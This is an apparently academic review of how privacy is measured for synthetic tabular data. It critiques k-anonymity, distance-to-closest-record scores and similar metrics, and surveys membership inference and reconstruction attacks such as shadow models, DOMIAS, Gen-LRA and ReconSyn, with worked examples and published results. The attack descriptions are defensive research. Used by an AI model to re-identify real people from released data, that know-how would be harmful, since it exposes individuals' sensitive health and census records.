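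A generator that outputs every training record five times would turn the twelve patients in the earlier worked example into sixty rows, with exact ages and full postcodes. The data holder had to blur those details and delete the 93-year-old man's record to reach k = 3. The copying generator would reach k = 5 without altering or deleting any record, and anyone who removed the duplicates would have the original file.

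l-diversity would expose this particular table, because each patient's five rows show the same diagnosis. But suppose instead that the training data consist of pairs of patients who share all their quasi-identifiers, one with asthma and the other with diabetes. Each class in the output then has five or more rows of each, in equal numbers. The table satisfies entropy 2-diversity, every class is at a distance of 0 from the overall distribution, and every original record is still there in full.

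A signalling generator starts from a fixed table that does not depend on the training data. Every class in it has six rows, two with asthma, two with diabetes and two with cancer. Suppose exactly one person from Tuvalu lives in the area. If that person's record is in the training data, the generator adds six rows with Tuvaluan nationality, two for each diagnosis. Otherwise it adds nothing. An attacker who knows this rule can tell with certainty from the output whether the person was in the training data. If the records come from an HIV clinic, the attacker also learns that the person is a patient there.

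| Generator | k | l-diversity | t-closeness | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | Fails | Fails | Nothing about anyone in the training data |
| Copying | 5 or more | Fails unless the original classes were diverse | Fails unless the original classes resembled the whole file | Every record |
| Signalling | 6 | Three equally common values per class | Distance 0 | Whether one person was in the training data |

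An ordinary Bayesian network can unintentionally behave much like the signalling generator. Suppose that one of 1,000 patients is from Tuvalu and that the fitted network has no arrows to or from nationality. About ten of every 10,000 synthetic rows will then have Tuvaluan nationality, with diagnoses in roughly the same proportions as in the rest of the table. If that patient had not been in the training data, a network that takes its list of nationalities from that data would never have produced the value. A data holder can avoid this by fixing the list in advance and giving every entry some minimum probability, but none of the three metrics would show whether this had been done.

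### What current software reports

The 500 synthetic records in the *riskutility* example came from a random generator of this kind, so they do not describe anyone and nobody could identify a real person from them. The package still prints the verdict "HIGH RISK", with the explanation that "unique records exist that can be directly identified". It reports 430 equivalence classes, 366 unique records and k = 1. The same 366 records fail l-diversity, and 395 of the 430 classes exceed the package's t-closeness threshold of 0.2.

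The paper acknowledges that four such detailed columns allow 2,040 combinations for only 500 records, so unique rows are to be expected and do not in themselves indicate a problem with the synthetic data. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the three metrics "apply equally to synthetic data". Drawing 100,000 rows with the same code would almost certainly have raised k above 5 and removed the warning about unique records, although the generator is equally harmless at either sample size.

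A longer case study in the documentation covers all three possibilities. It uses an invented survey of 1,000 people and three synthetic versions of it. The first was made by drawing every column separately, which destroys the relationships between columns. The second was made by resampling the survey records, adding noise to the incomes and replacing a fifth of the age groups at random. The third was a near-copy that kept every record but changed its income by a few per cent. The package rated all three versions as high risk, with five, five and six warnings respectively.

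According to the paper, the privacy models flag every version because they depend only on the structure of the released table. With 120 possible combinations and 1,000 records, some classes are small whatever the method. The near-copy has the same k as the original survey because its quasi-identifiers are unchanged. The paper rejects the near-copy and considers the version with separately drawn columns suitable for the public. Scores that compare each version with the original survey do separate the versions in the expected order.

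Table-only scores remain attractive partly because an auditor can compute them without seeing any sensitive data. *riskutility* cites this advantage for another such score, which measures how uniform the sensitive values are within each synthetic class. Habit is another reason. Ganev and De Cristofaro say that early synthetic data products largely followed the principles of traditional anonymisation, including k-anonymity. They argue that any claim of anonymity should account for the model that produced the data.

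*Synthcity* (Qian, Cebere and van der Schaar, 2023) describes another software library, with a broad range of generators and evaluation tools, and lists k-anonymity and l-diversity among its "well-established privacy metrics". The paper also notes that differential privacy is a property of the generator and not of the dataset, which makes it difficult to verify from a dataset alone. The same is true of leakage in general, which weakens the case for the two listed metrics.

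Delta-presence has also found a new use. In its original form it limits how confident an attacker can be that a listed person is in the released file. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, use a variant from the synthcity library as their measure of re-identification risk. They present TabSSD, a system in which a large language model writes programs that generate synthetic tables. To compute the score, they group the real training records into clusters of similar records, assign each synthetic record to one of those clusters, and calculate

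δ = largest value, over all clusters, of (real records in the cluster ÷ synthetic records in the cluster).

They repeat this with 2, 5, 10 and 15 clusters, keep the largest ratio, and treat lower values as safer. On US census records, the scores of the ten generators they compare range from 1.13 to 468.

An exact copy of the training table would score 1, because every cluster would contain equal numbers of real and synthetic records. This is the lowest possible score for a synthetic table of the same size with records in every cluster, since a surplus in one cluster requires a shortage in another. An exact copy therefore gets the best score when it should get the worst, so the metric fails the first condition of Trudslev and colleagues even though it uses both tables.

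This matters for TabSSD because it uses the score to choose between programs. It discards any program whose δ or running time is too high, then picks the remaining program with the smallest statistical error. A program that returned the training data would have no statistical error and an excellent δ. A separate distance test in the paper suggests that the chosen programs did not copy on this scale, but the selection rule would not have prevented such copying.

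### Where linkage survives

Linkage attacks are still a risk with synthetic data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has suggested that synthetic data make re-identification "virtually impossible". That may be true of fully synthetic data from a generator that has learned only general patterns, but three common situations do not meet those conditions.

One is partial synthesis, where every row still comes from a real person. For example, the data holder might keep the exact ages, sexes and postcodes of the twelve patients and replace only their diagnoses. A neighbour who knows a man of 45 in postcode 50122 can still find his row. The model generated the diagnosis in it, so it may be wrong, but the neighbour has confirmed that the man is a patient and can read any other column that the holder left unchanged. K-anonymity on the unchanged columns keeps its ordinary meaning here,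 because a count of rows is again a count of people. It also still has its usual limits, and a low count does not show how well the model's diagnoses match the real ones. The documentation of *riskutility* recommends scores that test this directly, by matching on the original quasi-identifiers and checking whether the attached value is correct.

Linkage also survives when a generator builds each synthetic record from one real record and its neighbours. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, examine three such methods, all of which companies or researchers have used to share health data. Each begins with a real record, the seed, finds the records most similar to it, and combines them with some randomness. SMOTE, the simplest, picks one neighbour and places the new record at a random point on the line between the two:

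synthetic record = seed + λ × (neighbour − seed), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Avatar, the basis of a commercial product, compresses the data to fewer dimensions and then takes a randomly weighted average of several neighbours. Simulant takes the value in each column from a randomly chosen neighbour, keeping strongly related columns together, and multiplies it by a little noise. Every synthetic record has a seed, so each row again corresponds to one real person, even if none of that person's values appear in it unchanged.

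Lautraite and colleagues try to trace synthetic records back to their seeds, the real records that produced them. They run the generator 200 times on the original data to estimate the range of outputs each seed tends to produce. For each released record, they then choose the seed under which it is most likely. This can beat a simple search for the nearest real record, because some seeds produce much more scattered outputs than others.

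The table gives the percentage of synthetic records that they linked to the right seed, with ten neighbours per seed.

| Dataset | Records | Random guess | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 449 | 0.2 | 47.5 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| AIDS trial | 2,139 | 0.05 | 53.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.005 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 1.8 |

In the AIDS trial, among the tenth of links made with the most confidence, 86 per cent were correct for SMOTE and 54 per cent for Avatar. These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker, who would not have the complete original dataset. Lautraite and colleagues acknowledge that the setting hardly corresponds to real life and offer the test as a benchmark. The test does show that the connection between a synthetic record and one real person persists, although fully synthetic data are supposed to remove it.

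Even here k-anonymity would be a poor measure of the risk. The housing data have nine continuous columns, and averages of continuous values almost never coincide, so practically every row Avatar produces is unique. The released table has k = 1 whether Avatar uses ten neighbours or a hundred, but the share of records the attack links correctly falls from 21.5 to about 4 per cent as the number of neighbours rises.

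The remaining situation is plain copying, where a generator that overfits can reproduce a training record exactly, much as language models can repeat passages of their training text. A linkage attack on the copied row then works as it did on Weld's. How much harm this does depends on the record. Pilgram and colleagues argue that similarity between a synthetic and a real record matters only to the extent that someone could identify the person from the real one. A copy of the 93-year-old's row exposes him, but a copied row with the values "over 65, takes a diuretic, no kidney injury" fits 204 of the 1,000 patients in the hospital file and exposes none of them.

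Counting people who share the same quasi-identifiers is therefore still useful if the evaluator counts real people, in the training data or in the population. The count shows whose records would be dangerous to copy, but not whether the generator has copied them. The evaluator can find that out only with access to the training data or the generator.

### Quasi-identifiers as a model of the attacker

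An evaluator can stop using k as a score and still use quasi-identifiers. Anyone who simulates an attack has to assume what the attacker already knows, and a list of quasi-identifiers can state that assumption. The main argument for keeping quasi-identifiers comes from the consensus study by Pilgram and colleagues.

The organisers used a Delphi process, in which experts rate a set of statements anonymously, see how the group rated them, and then rate them again. The organisers began with four published reviews of how researchers evaluate synthetic data. They then wrote a critical report on the existing metrics, ran simulations, and turned the main conclusions into statements. They invited 20 experts, of whom 13 took part and completed three rounds of rating on a five-point scale. Officials from six privacy and health regulators commented on the report but did not rate the statements.

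The rounds ended when the ratings no longer changed significantly, whether or not the panel agreed, so that nobody would feel pushed towards a consensus. The organisers counted a result as consensus if the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. By that standard, the panel agreed with ten of the eleven statements and was collectively uncertain about the eleventh, which proposed a threshold for membership disclosure.

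According to one of the ten, measures of disclosure should be based on quasi-identifiers. The data holder chooses these for each case and can include every column if the context calls for it. Much of the research on synthetic data instead assumes from the start that the attacker knows every column. Researchers who do this argue that it covers the worst case, avoids subjective choices, and is easier to automate.

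Pilgram and colleagues tested the claim about the worst case on ten health datasets, each with 50,000 records and 20 columns. They treated each dataset as a whole population, trained a generator on a random 10,000 of its records, and drew another random 10,000 as the attacker's targets. The simulated attacker declares that a target was in the training data if some synthetic record matches it on a chosen set of columns. They ran this attack with every possible set of columns, 1,048,575 for each dataset, and measured its success with the F1 score,

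F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of declared members who really were members, and recall is the share of real members whom the attacker finds.

In all ten datasets, the average score fell as the attacker used more columns. The highest score for each number of columns levelled off, then dropped sharply when the attacker used all 20. This happens because each additional column is another chance for the synthetic value to differ from the real one, so with enough columns almost nothing matches. An evaluator who matches on every column may therefore report a low risk when an attacker who knew fewer columns would have done better. Pilgram and colleagues recommend trying every combination of the quasi-identifiers and reporting the highest result as the worst case.

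The simulation is convincing on that narrow point, but it is weaker evidence that attackers who use only a few columns learn much. About a fifth of the targets were in the training data, so an attacker who labelled every target a member would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.33. Matching on sex alone gives the same result, because every target will have a match. Some of the higher scores for small sets of columns may reflect this kind of guessing. The panel agreed that F1 scores need to be compared with the score of an attacker who guesses.

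The panel's composition may also have influenced its conclusions. The organisers found 11 of the 20 invited experts through the editorial board of one journal and the committee of one conference, both specialising in data privacy. Those experts or the organisers recommended the other nine. Researchers in statistical disclosure control have worked with quasi-identifiers for decades, and a panel drawn mainly from machine learning might have been less ready to endorse them.

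Two of the 13 experts disagreed with the recommendation. In their comments, panel members objected that the choice of quasi-identifiers is subjective, as the example of obesity and kidney disease showed, and that a column can become a quasi-identifier years after the release as new sources appear. They also objected that any column could be a quasi-identifier for some attacker, so an evaluation should consider whole records. The Netflix attack supports this view, since almost any handful of ratings could identify a subscriber.

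Pilgram and colleagues accept that treating every column as a quasi-identifier may be most prudent. Their simulation shows that an evaluator who does this would also have to try every combination of columns, and the number of combinations doubles with each added column. Twenty columns give about a million combinations, and forty give more than a trillion.

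## Measuring the distance between synthetic and real records

An evaluator can avoid choosing quasi-identifiers by measuring how similar whole synthetic records are to real ones. If a generator has copied its training data, some of its output should be unusually close to real records. Pilgram and colleagues report that scores based on this similarity are the most common privacy metrics for synthetic data. Unlike k-anonymity, these scores compare the released table with the training data. They are good at detecting large-scale copying, but a table can pass all of them and still reveal who was in the training data.

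### Three scores and a pass mark

Each score starts from a distance between two records. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual version, which adds the distance between the numerical values to the number of categorical columns in which the records differ.

The distance to closest record (DCR) runs from a synthetic record s to the most similar record x in the training data:

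DCR(s) = smallest value, over all training records x, of dist(s, x).

The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides that distance, d₁, by the distance to the second most similar training record, d₂:

NNDR(s) = d₁(s) ÷ d₂(s).

A ratio near 0 means s is far closer to one real person than to anybody else, and a ratio near 1 means s is about equally close to two people. Evaluators use the ratio as extra protection for outliers, because even when s seems far from a real person, it can still point to that person if nobody else is nearby.

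The identical match share (IMS) counts exact copies:

IMS = synthetic records identical to some training record ÷ all synthetic records.

The twelve patients from the earlier worked example can serve as training data, with age, sex, postcode and diagnosis as columns. Age differences are divided by 62, the gap between the youngest and the oldest. A synthetic man of 46 from postcode 50122 with cancer differs from patient 6 by only one year of age, so his DCR is 1/62, or 0.016. The next closest patient, a woman of 47, is at a distance of 1.016, so the NNDR is also 0.016. This record could be a lightly disguised copy of patient 6. A synthetic woman of 44 from postcode 50121 with diabetes has a DCR of 1.03 and an NNDR of 0.91, so her record does not single out any one patient.

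A small distance is not enough to prove copying, because synthetic rows also match real people by chance. Evaluators therefore keep some real records out of training. The distances from these holdout data to the training data show how close real people from the same population normally are to each other. A synthetic table passes the DCR test if

5th percentile of DCR for synthetic records ≥ 5th percentile of DCR for holdout records.

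The NNDR test compares ratios in the same way, and a table passes the IMS test if its synthetic records include no more exact matches than the holdout records do. The strictest evaluators require a table to pass all three tests.

Suppose there are 1,000 training records, 1,000 holdout records and three synthetic tables of 1,000 rows each. The 5th percentile is then roughly the 50th-smallest distance. A near-copy lies 0.001 from a real record, perhaps because only the last digit of an income has changed.

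| Records compared with the training data | Exact matches | 50th-smallest distance | DCR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 3 | 0.10 | Baseline |
| Synthetic table with no near-copies | 2 | 0.12 | Passes |
| Synthetic table with 49 near-copies | 0 | 0.12 | Passes |
| Synthetic table with 600 near-copies | 0 | 0.001 | Fails |

The test flags the table that consists mostly of near-copies, even though that table contains no exact matches. But it passes a table that exposes 49 patients, because only the 50th-smallest distance counts. Under the same rule, a table of 100,000 rows could pass with 4,999 near-copies.

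Some researchers report the mean DCR without the baseline and treat a higher value as safer. The paper that introduced the diffusion model TabDDPM evaluated privacy only in this way.

### What the scores do well

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined what twelve synthetic data companies said about privacy. Nine used at least one of the three scores. The other three companies used filters that delete synthetic records too close to real ones. Five of the twelve did not offer differential privacy, so these checks were their main evidence that a table was safe.

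Much of this popularity comes from how little computing DCR needs. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) compared the computing requirements of several methods on training sets of 1,000 records. DCR needed one trained generator and less than 0.2 seconds of further computing. The most powerful attack tested needed 1,200 trained generators, plus extra real data amounting to 20 to 74 times the training set. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a data holder with billions of records who releases a new synthetic table every week. Retraining the generator many times before each release would delay the data until they had lost much of their value.

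The best evidence for the scores comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2025), which simulated leaks by mixing a known share of training records into a table of other real records. DCR and IMS were close to 0 when the table contained no training records and reached their maximum of 1 when it contained all of them.

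They also overfit a language-model generator by training it until its error on unseen data was twice the minimum. The DCR score rose from almost 0 to 0.53 on US census records, 0.48 on Texas hospital records and 0.57 on records from the 1940 census. IMS rose to 0.87 and 0.94 on the two sets of census records but only to 0.016 on the hospital records, where the generator presumably produced mostly near-copies, which a count of exact matches misses.

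The scores also agreed closely with simulated attacks that used only the released data and some background knowledge. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators might choose a method for its stability and speed, which would favour the simple scores. They left out attacks in which the attacker retrains the generator, because they consider the necessary access and computing power unrealistic in most cases. Several of them work for Aindo, a synthetic data company.

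### Attacks on data that passed

Yao and colleagues included the membership inference attacks that this experiment left out. In these attacks, the attacker guesses from a generator's output whether a given record was in the training data. The measure of success here is the AUC, which is 0.5 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who perfectly separates training records from other records.

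They began with three older generators: one that samples each column separately, a Bayesian network called Baynet, and CTGAN, a generative adversarial network. They trained each generator separately on the US census extract known as Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a sample of the UK census. They produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from these nine combinations. They attacked 100 training records in each combination, chosen for being unusually far from their neighbours.

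In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. Both exceptions involved Baynet. On the UK census, 12 per cent of its datasets failed at least one test, though only 1.1 per cent failed the DCR test. On the bank records, 0.4 per cent failed at least one test and none failed the DCR test. Yet in most of the nine combinations, the attack reached an AUC of 0.6 or more for a substantial share of the 100 targets, and 0.8 or more for some.

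Choosing isolated records could have exaggerated the danger, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination, Baynet with the Adult data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. All the synthetic datasets had passed, and every one still passed the DCR test when they moved the cut-off to any point between 0 and the 10th percentile.

Yao and colleagues found similar results for two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. They trained ten of each and drew one dataset from every model, and all twenty datasets passed the DCR test. They then mixed 200 members of the training data with 200 outsiders and tried to pick out the members, counting only those the attack could identify without misidentifying any outsider. The attack found more than 5 per cent of the members for most of the datasets, and more than 10 per cent for some, using the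 output alone. With access to the models' internal parameters, it found more than 20 per cent for all ten TabDDPM models and over half of the ClavaDDPM models.

Yao and colleagues conclude that distance is also useless as a graded measure of privacy risk, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the Baynet and Adult combination, they plotted each target's AUC against the mean DCR of the datasets used to attack it and found no relationship. The plot was unlikely to reveal one, because the training sets behind those datasets differed by only one record. The mean DCR would therefore be expected to vary little, while the AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 1.

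For the diffusion models, they compared the mean DCR of each dataset with the share of members that the attack found:

| Generator | Correlation, output only | Correlation, full access |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

If a greater distance meant better privacy, these correlations would be clearly negative, but the largest is positive, at 0.47. Each correlation uses only ten datasets, so that value could easily be due to chance, and a moderate relationship in either direction could have gone undetected.

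### The only person from "Holland-Netherlands"

The most exposed record in the nine combinations belongs to the only person in the Adult data whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92 per cent of CTGAN's synthetic datasets when Yao and colleagues included the record in the training data, and in none when they left it out. An attacker who checked only for this value would be right 96 per cent of the time if the record had an even chance of being included. The general-purpose attack, which had to detect this pattern unaided, reached an AUC of 0.94.

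Every dataset from this combination passed all three tests. The synthetic rows with the revealing country were not even the closest to the person's real record, because they could differ from it in every other column. The lone Tuvaluan patient in the invented hospital file is exposed in the same way.

An evaluator could catch this case by checking for values that occur only once in the training data. But a rare combination of common values can identify someone just as well, and nobody can list all such combinations in advance.

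### Distance against attack in 2026

Scassola and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with eleven generators on three datasets. DCR showed a leak in 3 of the 33 pairings of generator and dataset. They had enough computing power to run the most demanding attack on only 21 pairings, and it detected a leak in 19 when it targeted the most isolated record but in only 9 when it targeted a typical one. The distance scores therefore look much worse when judged by how well the most unusual person is protected. The three researchers also work for Aindo and were promoting their own attack, which needs less computation, but their finding on DCR goes against the conclusion that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, including one of the three, had drawn a few months earlier.

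The next table gives their results for the seven generators they tested with both methods on the Adult data. A score above 50 indicates a leak. PrivBayes is a Bayesian network with differential privacy, and lower values of its epsilon parameter give more protection.

| Generator | DCR score | Attack on the most isolated record |
|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 76.4 | 82.8 |
| SynthPop | 56.6 | 79.0 |
| Aindo | 47.8 | 63.3 |
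| PrivBayes, epsilon 1,000 | 34.0 | 80.3 |
| ARF | 19.7 | 62.6 |
| CTGAN | 12.5 | 59.2 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 0.7 | 51.1 |

The pass mark works badly here. PrivBayes with an epsilon of 1,000, a setting that gives almost no protection, passes comfortably even though the attack nearly always does well against it. The ranking is more informative. The two columns put the seven generators in the same order except for that one, and their rank correlation is 0.89. Distance may therefore help show which of several very different generators leaks more, even if it is little use for comparing different runs of the same one. This is probably because generators that imitate the data more faithfully both produce records closer to real ones and leak more.

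Scores from different datasets are harder to compare. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that DCR scores on financial data seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the generator. The scores also had no apparent relationship with epsilon, so tightening the formal limit on leakage did not visibly improve them.

Avatar, the commercial method that averages a patient's neighbours, shows how such scores can mislead. According to Lautraite and colleagues, its developers claimed "no risk of reidentification" and supported this with DCR, NNDR and two scores of their own. One of these, the hidden rate, is the share of real patients whose nearest synthetic record is not the one made from their own data. A high hidden rate means that an attacker who picks the nearest record will usually be wrong, but a better method, such as the likelihood-based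 attack described earlier, could still succeed.

### Why distances miss leaks

The first cause is that a percentile or an average describes the whole table, while a leak may affect only one person. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a synthetic table containing every outlier in the training data, each moved by an imperceptible amount. They then added copies of a single harmless point, five times as many as there were training records. The table passed all three tests because these copies far outnumbered the outliers. No data holder would produce such a table by accident, but for the same reason the tests would also pass any generator that copies the records of a few unusual people and handles everyone else's well.

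Equal weighting of columns causes a different kind of error. Adult has fifteen columns, and a country that helps identify someone adds no more to the distance than a mismatch in marital status. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a distance that counts the share of columns in which two records differ, and notes that it ignores the size of numerical differences. With exact ages, 45 is then as far from 46 as it is from 93. An evaluator could give more weight to the columns that identify people, but would first have to choose those quasi-identifiers, which whole-record distances were supposed to make unnecessary.

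A small distance can also occur without a privacy leak. *PRIVET* (2025) points out that a real record in a dense region lies near the synthetic data whether or not the generator trained on it, so a raw distance mostly reflects how dense the region is. Even a record copied from the training data may be harmless if many people share the copied details, but a single score for the whole table does not distinguish harmless copies from harmful ones.

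The most basic problem with these scores, as with k-anonymity, is that they do not depend on what the generator would have produced without a particular person's data. Holdout data give a different baseline by showing how close other people are to the training records. In the "Holland-Netherlands" case, the only evidence of a leak is the difference between the outputs with and without one record.

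The holdout baseline also makes it easier for imperfect generators to pass. A generator that distorts every record a little will produce rows that lie further from the training data than real holdout records do, so it can leak a good deal before the 5th percentile of its distances falls below the baseline. This would explain why so many leaky datasets pass.

In another of Ganev and De Cristofaro's examples, a data holder publishes the holdout records themselves as "synthetic" data. The two sets of distances are then identical, so the published table passes every test even though it exposes half of the sensitive records.

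### When the scores themselves leak

Some companies let customers generate synthetic tables, alter them and see the exact scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro show that this creates a new leak, however well the generator protects privacy. Suppose a table has 12 exact matches with the training data. A customer adds one row describing an acquaintance, and the count rises to 13. The acquaintance's record must be in the training data, because nothing else has changed and the count contains no randomness.

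This attack needs two queries and takes less than a second. In tests, it was right every time against five generators, while three established membership attacks had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95. An attacker who knows everything about a person except one sensitive value can find that value in a similar way, by trying each possibility and seeing which produces a match.

A more ambitious attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records that the attacker does not know beforehand. It looks for sparse regions in the generator's output, where outliers are likely. It then uses the scores to calculate a candidate record's distance from the nearest real one, and adjusts the candidate until that distance is zero. The attacker needs one trained generator and access to the scores, but no real data. Across five generators and several datasets, ReconSyn recovered between 78 and 100 per cent of the outliers in the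 training data.

Most of that leakage can come through the scores. With CTGAN trained on Adult, sampling alone recovered almost none of the outliers, while the search guided by the scores recovered 80 per cent. Training the generator with differential privacy does not stop the attack, because the company still computes the scores from the unprotected records. The company could also add noise to the scores, but every new table needs a new check, and these checks would soon use up the total permitted leakage.

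Filters that delete synthetic records near real ones can also reveal the real ones. In a two-column example, Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 tables from a known distribution, without training a generator, and applied such a filter. The deletions left holes around isolated real records, which showed exactly where those records were. With many columns, the holes are much harder to find unless the attacker is looking for a specific record.

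These attacks depend on repeated access to exact scores or very large amounts of filtered output. A hospital that runs the tests once in private and publishes a single table gives an attacker neither. The hospital still faces the problem that Yao and colleagues found, because their attacks did not use the scores.

### A check for copying

The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed in its fourth recommendation (R4) that evaluators should not report privacy using a similarity metric alone. The recommendation still allows evaluators to use distances as part of a simulated membership or attribute attack, where they can measure how much the distances help the attacker.

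Pilgram and colleagues worry mainly about false alarms, which lead data holders to distort harmless data, whereas Yao and colleagues worry about leaks that the scores miss. The holdout baseline does not reliably prevent false alarms. In one simulation, Pilgram and colleagues created populations of 100,000 people. Within each population, everyone shared their quasi-identifiers with the same number of others, from 0 to 19. They drew samples of different sizes, set aside a fifth of each as holdout data, and used a "generator" that only resampled the training records. They then looked for matches between its output and the holdout data, which should be common if many people share the same quasi-identifiers.

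In small samples, even the safest population had few matches, so it looked much like the most exposed one. The difference became clear only as the samples grew. A small holdout set rarely includes another person with the same details, so an evaluator may mistake a harmless copy for a dangerous one. Pilgram and colleagues could not say how large a sample needs to be.

R4 is a sound rule for reporting, but distances are still worth computing. When Scassola and colleagues planted copies of real records, their DCR score rose with the number of copies, as it had for Plasencia Palacios and colleagues. A failed test is therefore a good reason to inspect the closest pairs of records and check how many people in the population share the copied details. Developers can also compute DCR while training a generator and stop when the distances begin to shrink suspiciously, before the generator has memorised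 much of the data.

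## Membership inference attacks

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a person's record and a generator's output, and guesses whether the record was in the training data. The evaluator who stages the attack knows the right answer, and so can calculate the attacker's success rate. Unlike distance scores, this rate measures how much the output reveals about who was in the training data.

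### The membership game

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, set out the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population, trains a generator on it and produces a synthetic table.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a target record from the training set, and on tails draws one from the population.
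3. The attacker receives the target record and whatever else the rules allow, such as the synthetic table or the trained model.
4. The attacker guesses "in" or "out".

According to *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Homer and colleagues carried out the first membership inference attack, on published genomic data. Given a person's genome, they could tell whether that person was among the participants. One participant barely changes the average at any single position in the genome, but these small changes add up over a very large number of positions.

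Sankararaman and colleagues then connected the attack to hypothesis testing. If the attacker knows how probable the output is in both cases, the best possible test uses the likelihood ratio,

Λ = P(output | record in training data) ÷ P(output | record not in training data).

By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test finds more members at the same rate of false alarms.

For the invented hospital file, a synthetic table of 1,000 rows has a 63 per cent chance of containing a 93-year-old if the one real patient of that age was in the training data, and no chance otherwise. An attacker who sees a 93-year-old in the table can be certain that the patient was in the training data. If there is none, Λ is 0.37, and the probability that he was in the training data falls from 50 to 27 per cent. The attacker wins this game 82 per cent of the time. Against a generator trained at a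 different hospital, the same attacker would win only half the time, even if some of its tables were identical to the first generator's, so the game measures the process that produced the table.

Yao and colleagues describe membership inference as an upper bound on more serious threats, such as attribute inference and reconstruction. This is because an attacker can use a more ambitious attack to play the membership game. Suppose someone can predict a diagnosis correctly for 80 per cent of people in the training data, but for only 60 per cent of similar people outside it. An attacker who already knows the target's diagnosis can run the prediction and guess "in" whenever it is correct. That guess is right for 80 per cent of members and 40 per cent of outsiders, or 60 per cent overall. In general,

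membership accuracy = ½ + ½ × (prediction success on members − prediction success on outsiders).

If no membership attack could exceed 55 per cent accuracy, no attack could predict diagnoses more than 10 percentage points better for members than for outsiders. But this limit depends on the best possible membership attack, and evaluators rarely know whether they have tested it.

### Training shadow models

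Attackers seldom know the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate them. They train their own copies of the generator, called shadow models, some with the target's record and some without, and compare the outputs.

TAPAS, a toolbox by Houssiau and colleagues for attacking synthetic data, includes a simple attack that *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) applied to synthetic behavioural health data from AIM, a differentially private generator. The attacker knows the target's values and has a random half of the real data for calibration. Over many runs of AIM, the attacker records the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record and uses these distances to set a cut-off. If a new synthetic table contains a record within the cut-off, the attacker guesses that the target was in the training data.

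Meeus and colleagues extended TAPAS, and Yao and colleagues used the extended version on older generators such as Bayesian networks. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary data, which are records from the same population as the training data but with no overlap.
2. The attacker draws 1,000 datasets from them, adds the target's record to exactly half, and trains a shadow model on each.
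3. Each shadow model produces a synthetic table. The attacker counts how many rows match the target on each of many random subsets of the columns.
4. The attacker trains a classifier on these counts to distinguish tables made with the target from tables made without it.
5. The classifier then gives its verdict on the table that the data holder released.

The counts can reveal leaks that a whole-record distance misses. For example, only one person in the Adult data is from "Holland-Netherlands", so counts on the country column alone can reveal a leak about that person.

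The attacker needs only the released table from the data holder, but must know how the generator was trained and must repeat the work for every target. To measure how well the attack did, Yao and colleagues trained another 1,000 generators per target, half on the real training data and half on the same data with the target replaced by a random outsider.

*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, made such attacks central to the field. They trained shadow models with and without a target's record, summarised each synthetic table by features such as the frequency of each value, and used a classifier to tell the tables apart. They concluded that synthetic data either failed to prevent inference attacks or lost much of their usefulness, and so offered no better trade-off than traditional anonymisation. It was also harder to predict which details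 a generator would preserve, and therefore whom it would expose.

### Comparing densities

Van Breugel and colleagues designed DOMIAS, an attack that does not involve training any copies of the generator. The attacker has the synthetic table S and a reference set R of real records from the same population. The attacker estimates how densely each of them covers the area around the target x, and calculates

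score(x) = p_S(x) ÷ p_R(x).

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 reference records resemble the target, but 8 in every 1,000 synthetic records do. The score is 8/2 = 4, which suggests that the generator has overfitted to somebody with similar characteristics, possibly the target. Unlike raw distances, this ratio accounts for how common the target's characteristics are. A target with common characteristics may have many close synthetic neighbours and still score about 1, because close neighbours are just as common in the reference set.

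Ward and colleagues object that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. A generator that produces too many elderly patients will give every elderly person a high score, whether or not that person was in the training data. Their own attack, Gen-LRA, measures how much the target's record helps to explain the synthetic data:

score(x) = log p(S | R with x added) − log p(S | R).

A membership inference attack can examine the synthetic records nearest to the target. If adding the target to the reference data makes those records look much more likely, the target probably contributed to them.

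Ward and colleagues compared nine membership inference attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, made from 35 real datasets with nine kinds of generator. Their own attack, Gen-LRA, came first in more than twice as many runs as any other. Although they were testing their own method, the breadth of the comparison makes the result more convincing.

### Attacking diffusion models

Diffusion models for tables take longer to train, so training 1,000 shadow models per target is rarely practical. Wu and colleagues' attack from MIDST, a competition on membership inference against such models, works for any number of targets once the attacker has trained it.

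A diffusion model's error in removing noise, or loss, is often smaller for records it has trained on. The attacker exploits this difference in four steps:

1. Draw shadow datasets from auxiliary data and train a diffusion model on each. Yao and colleagues used 20.
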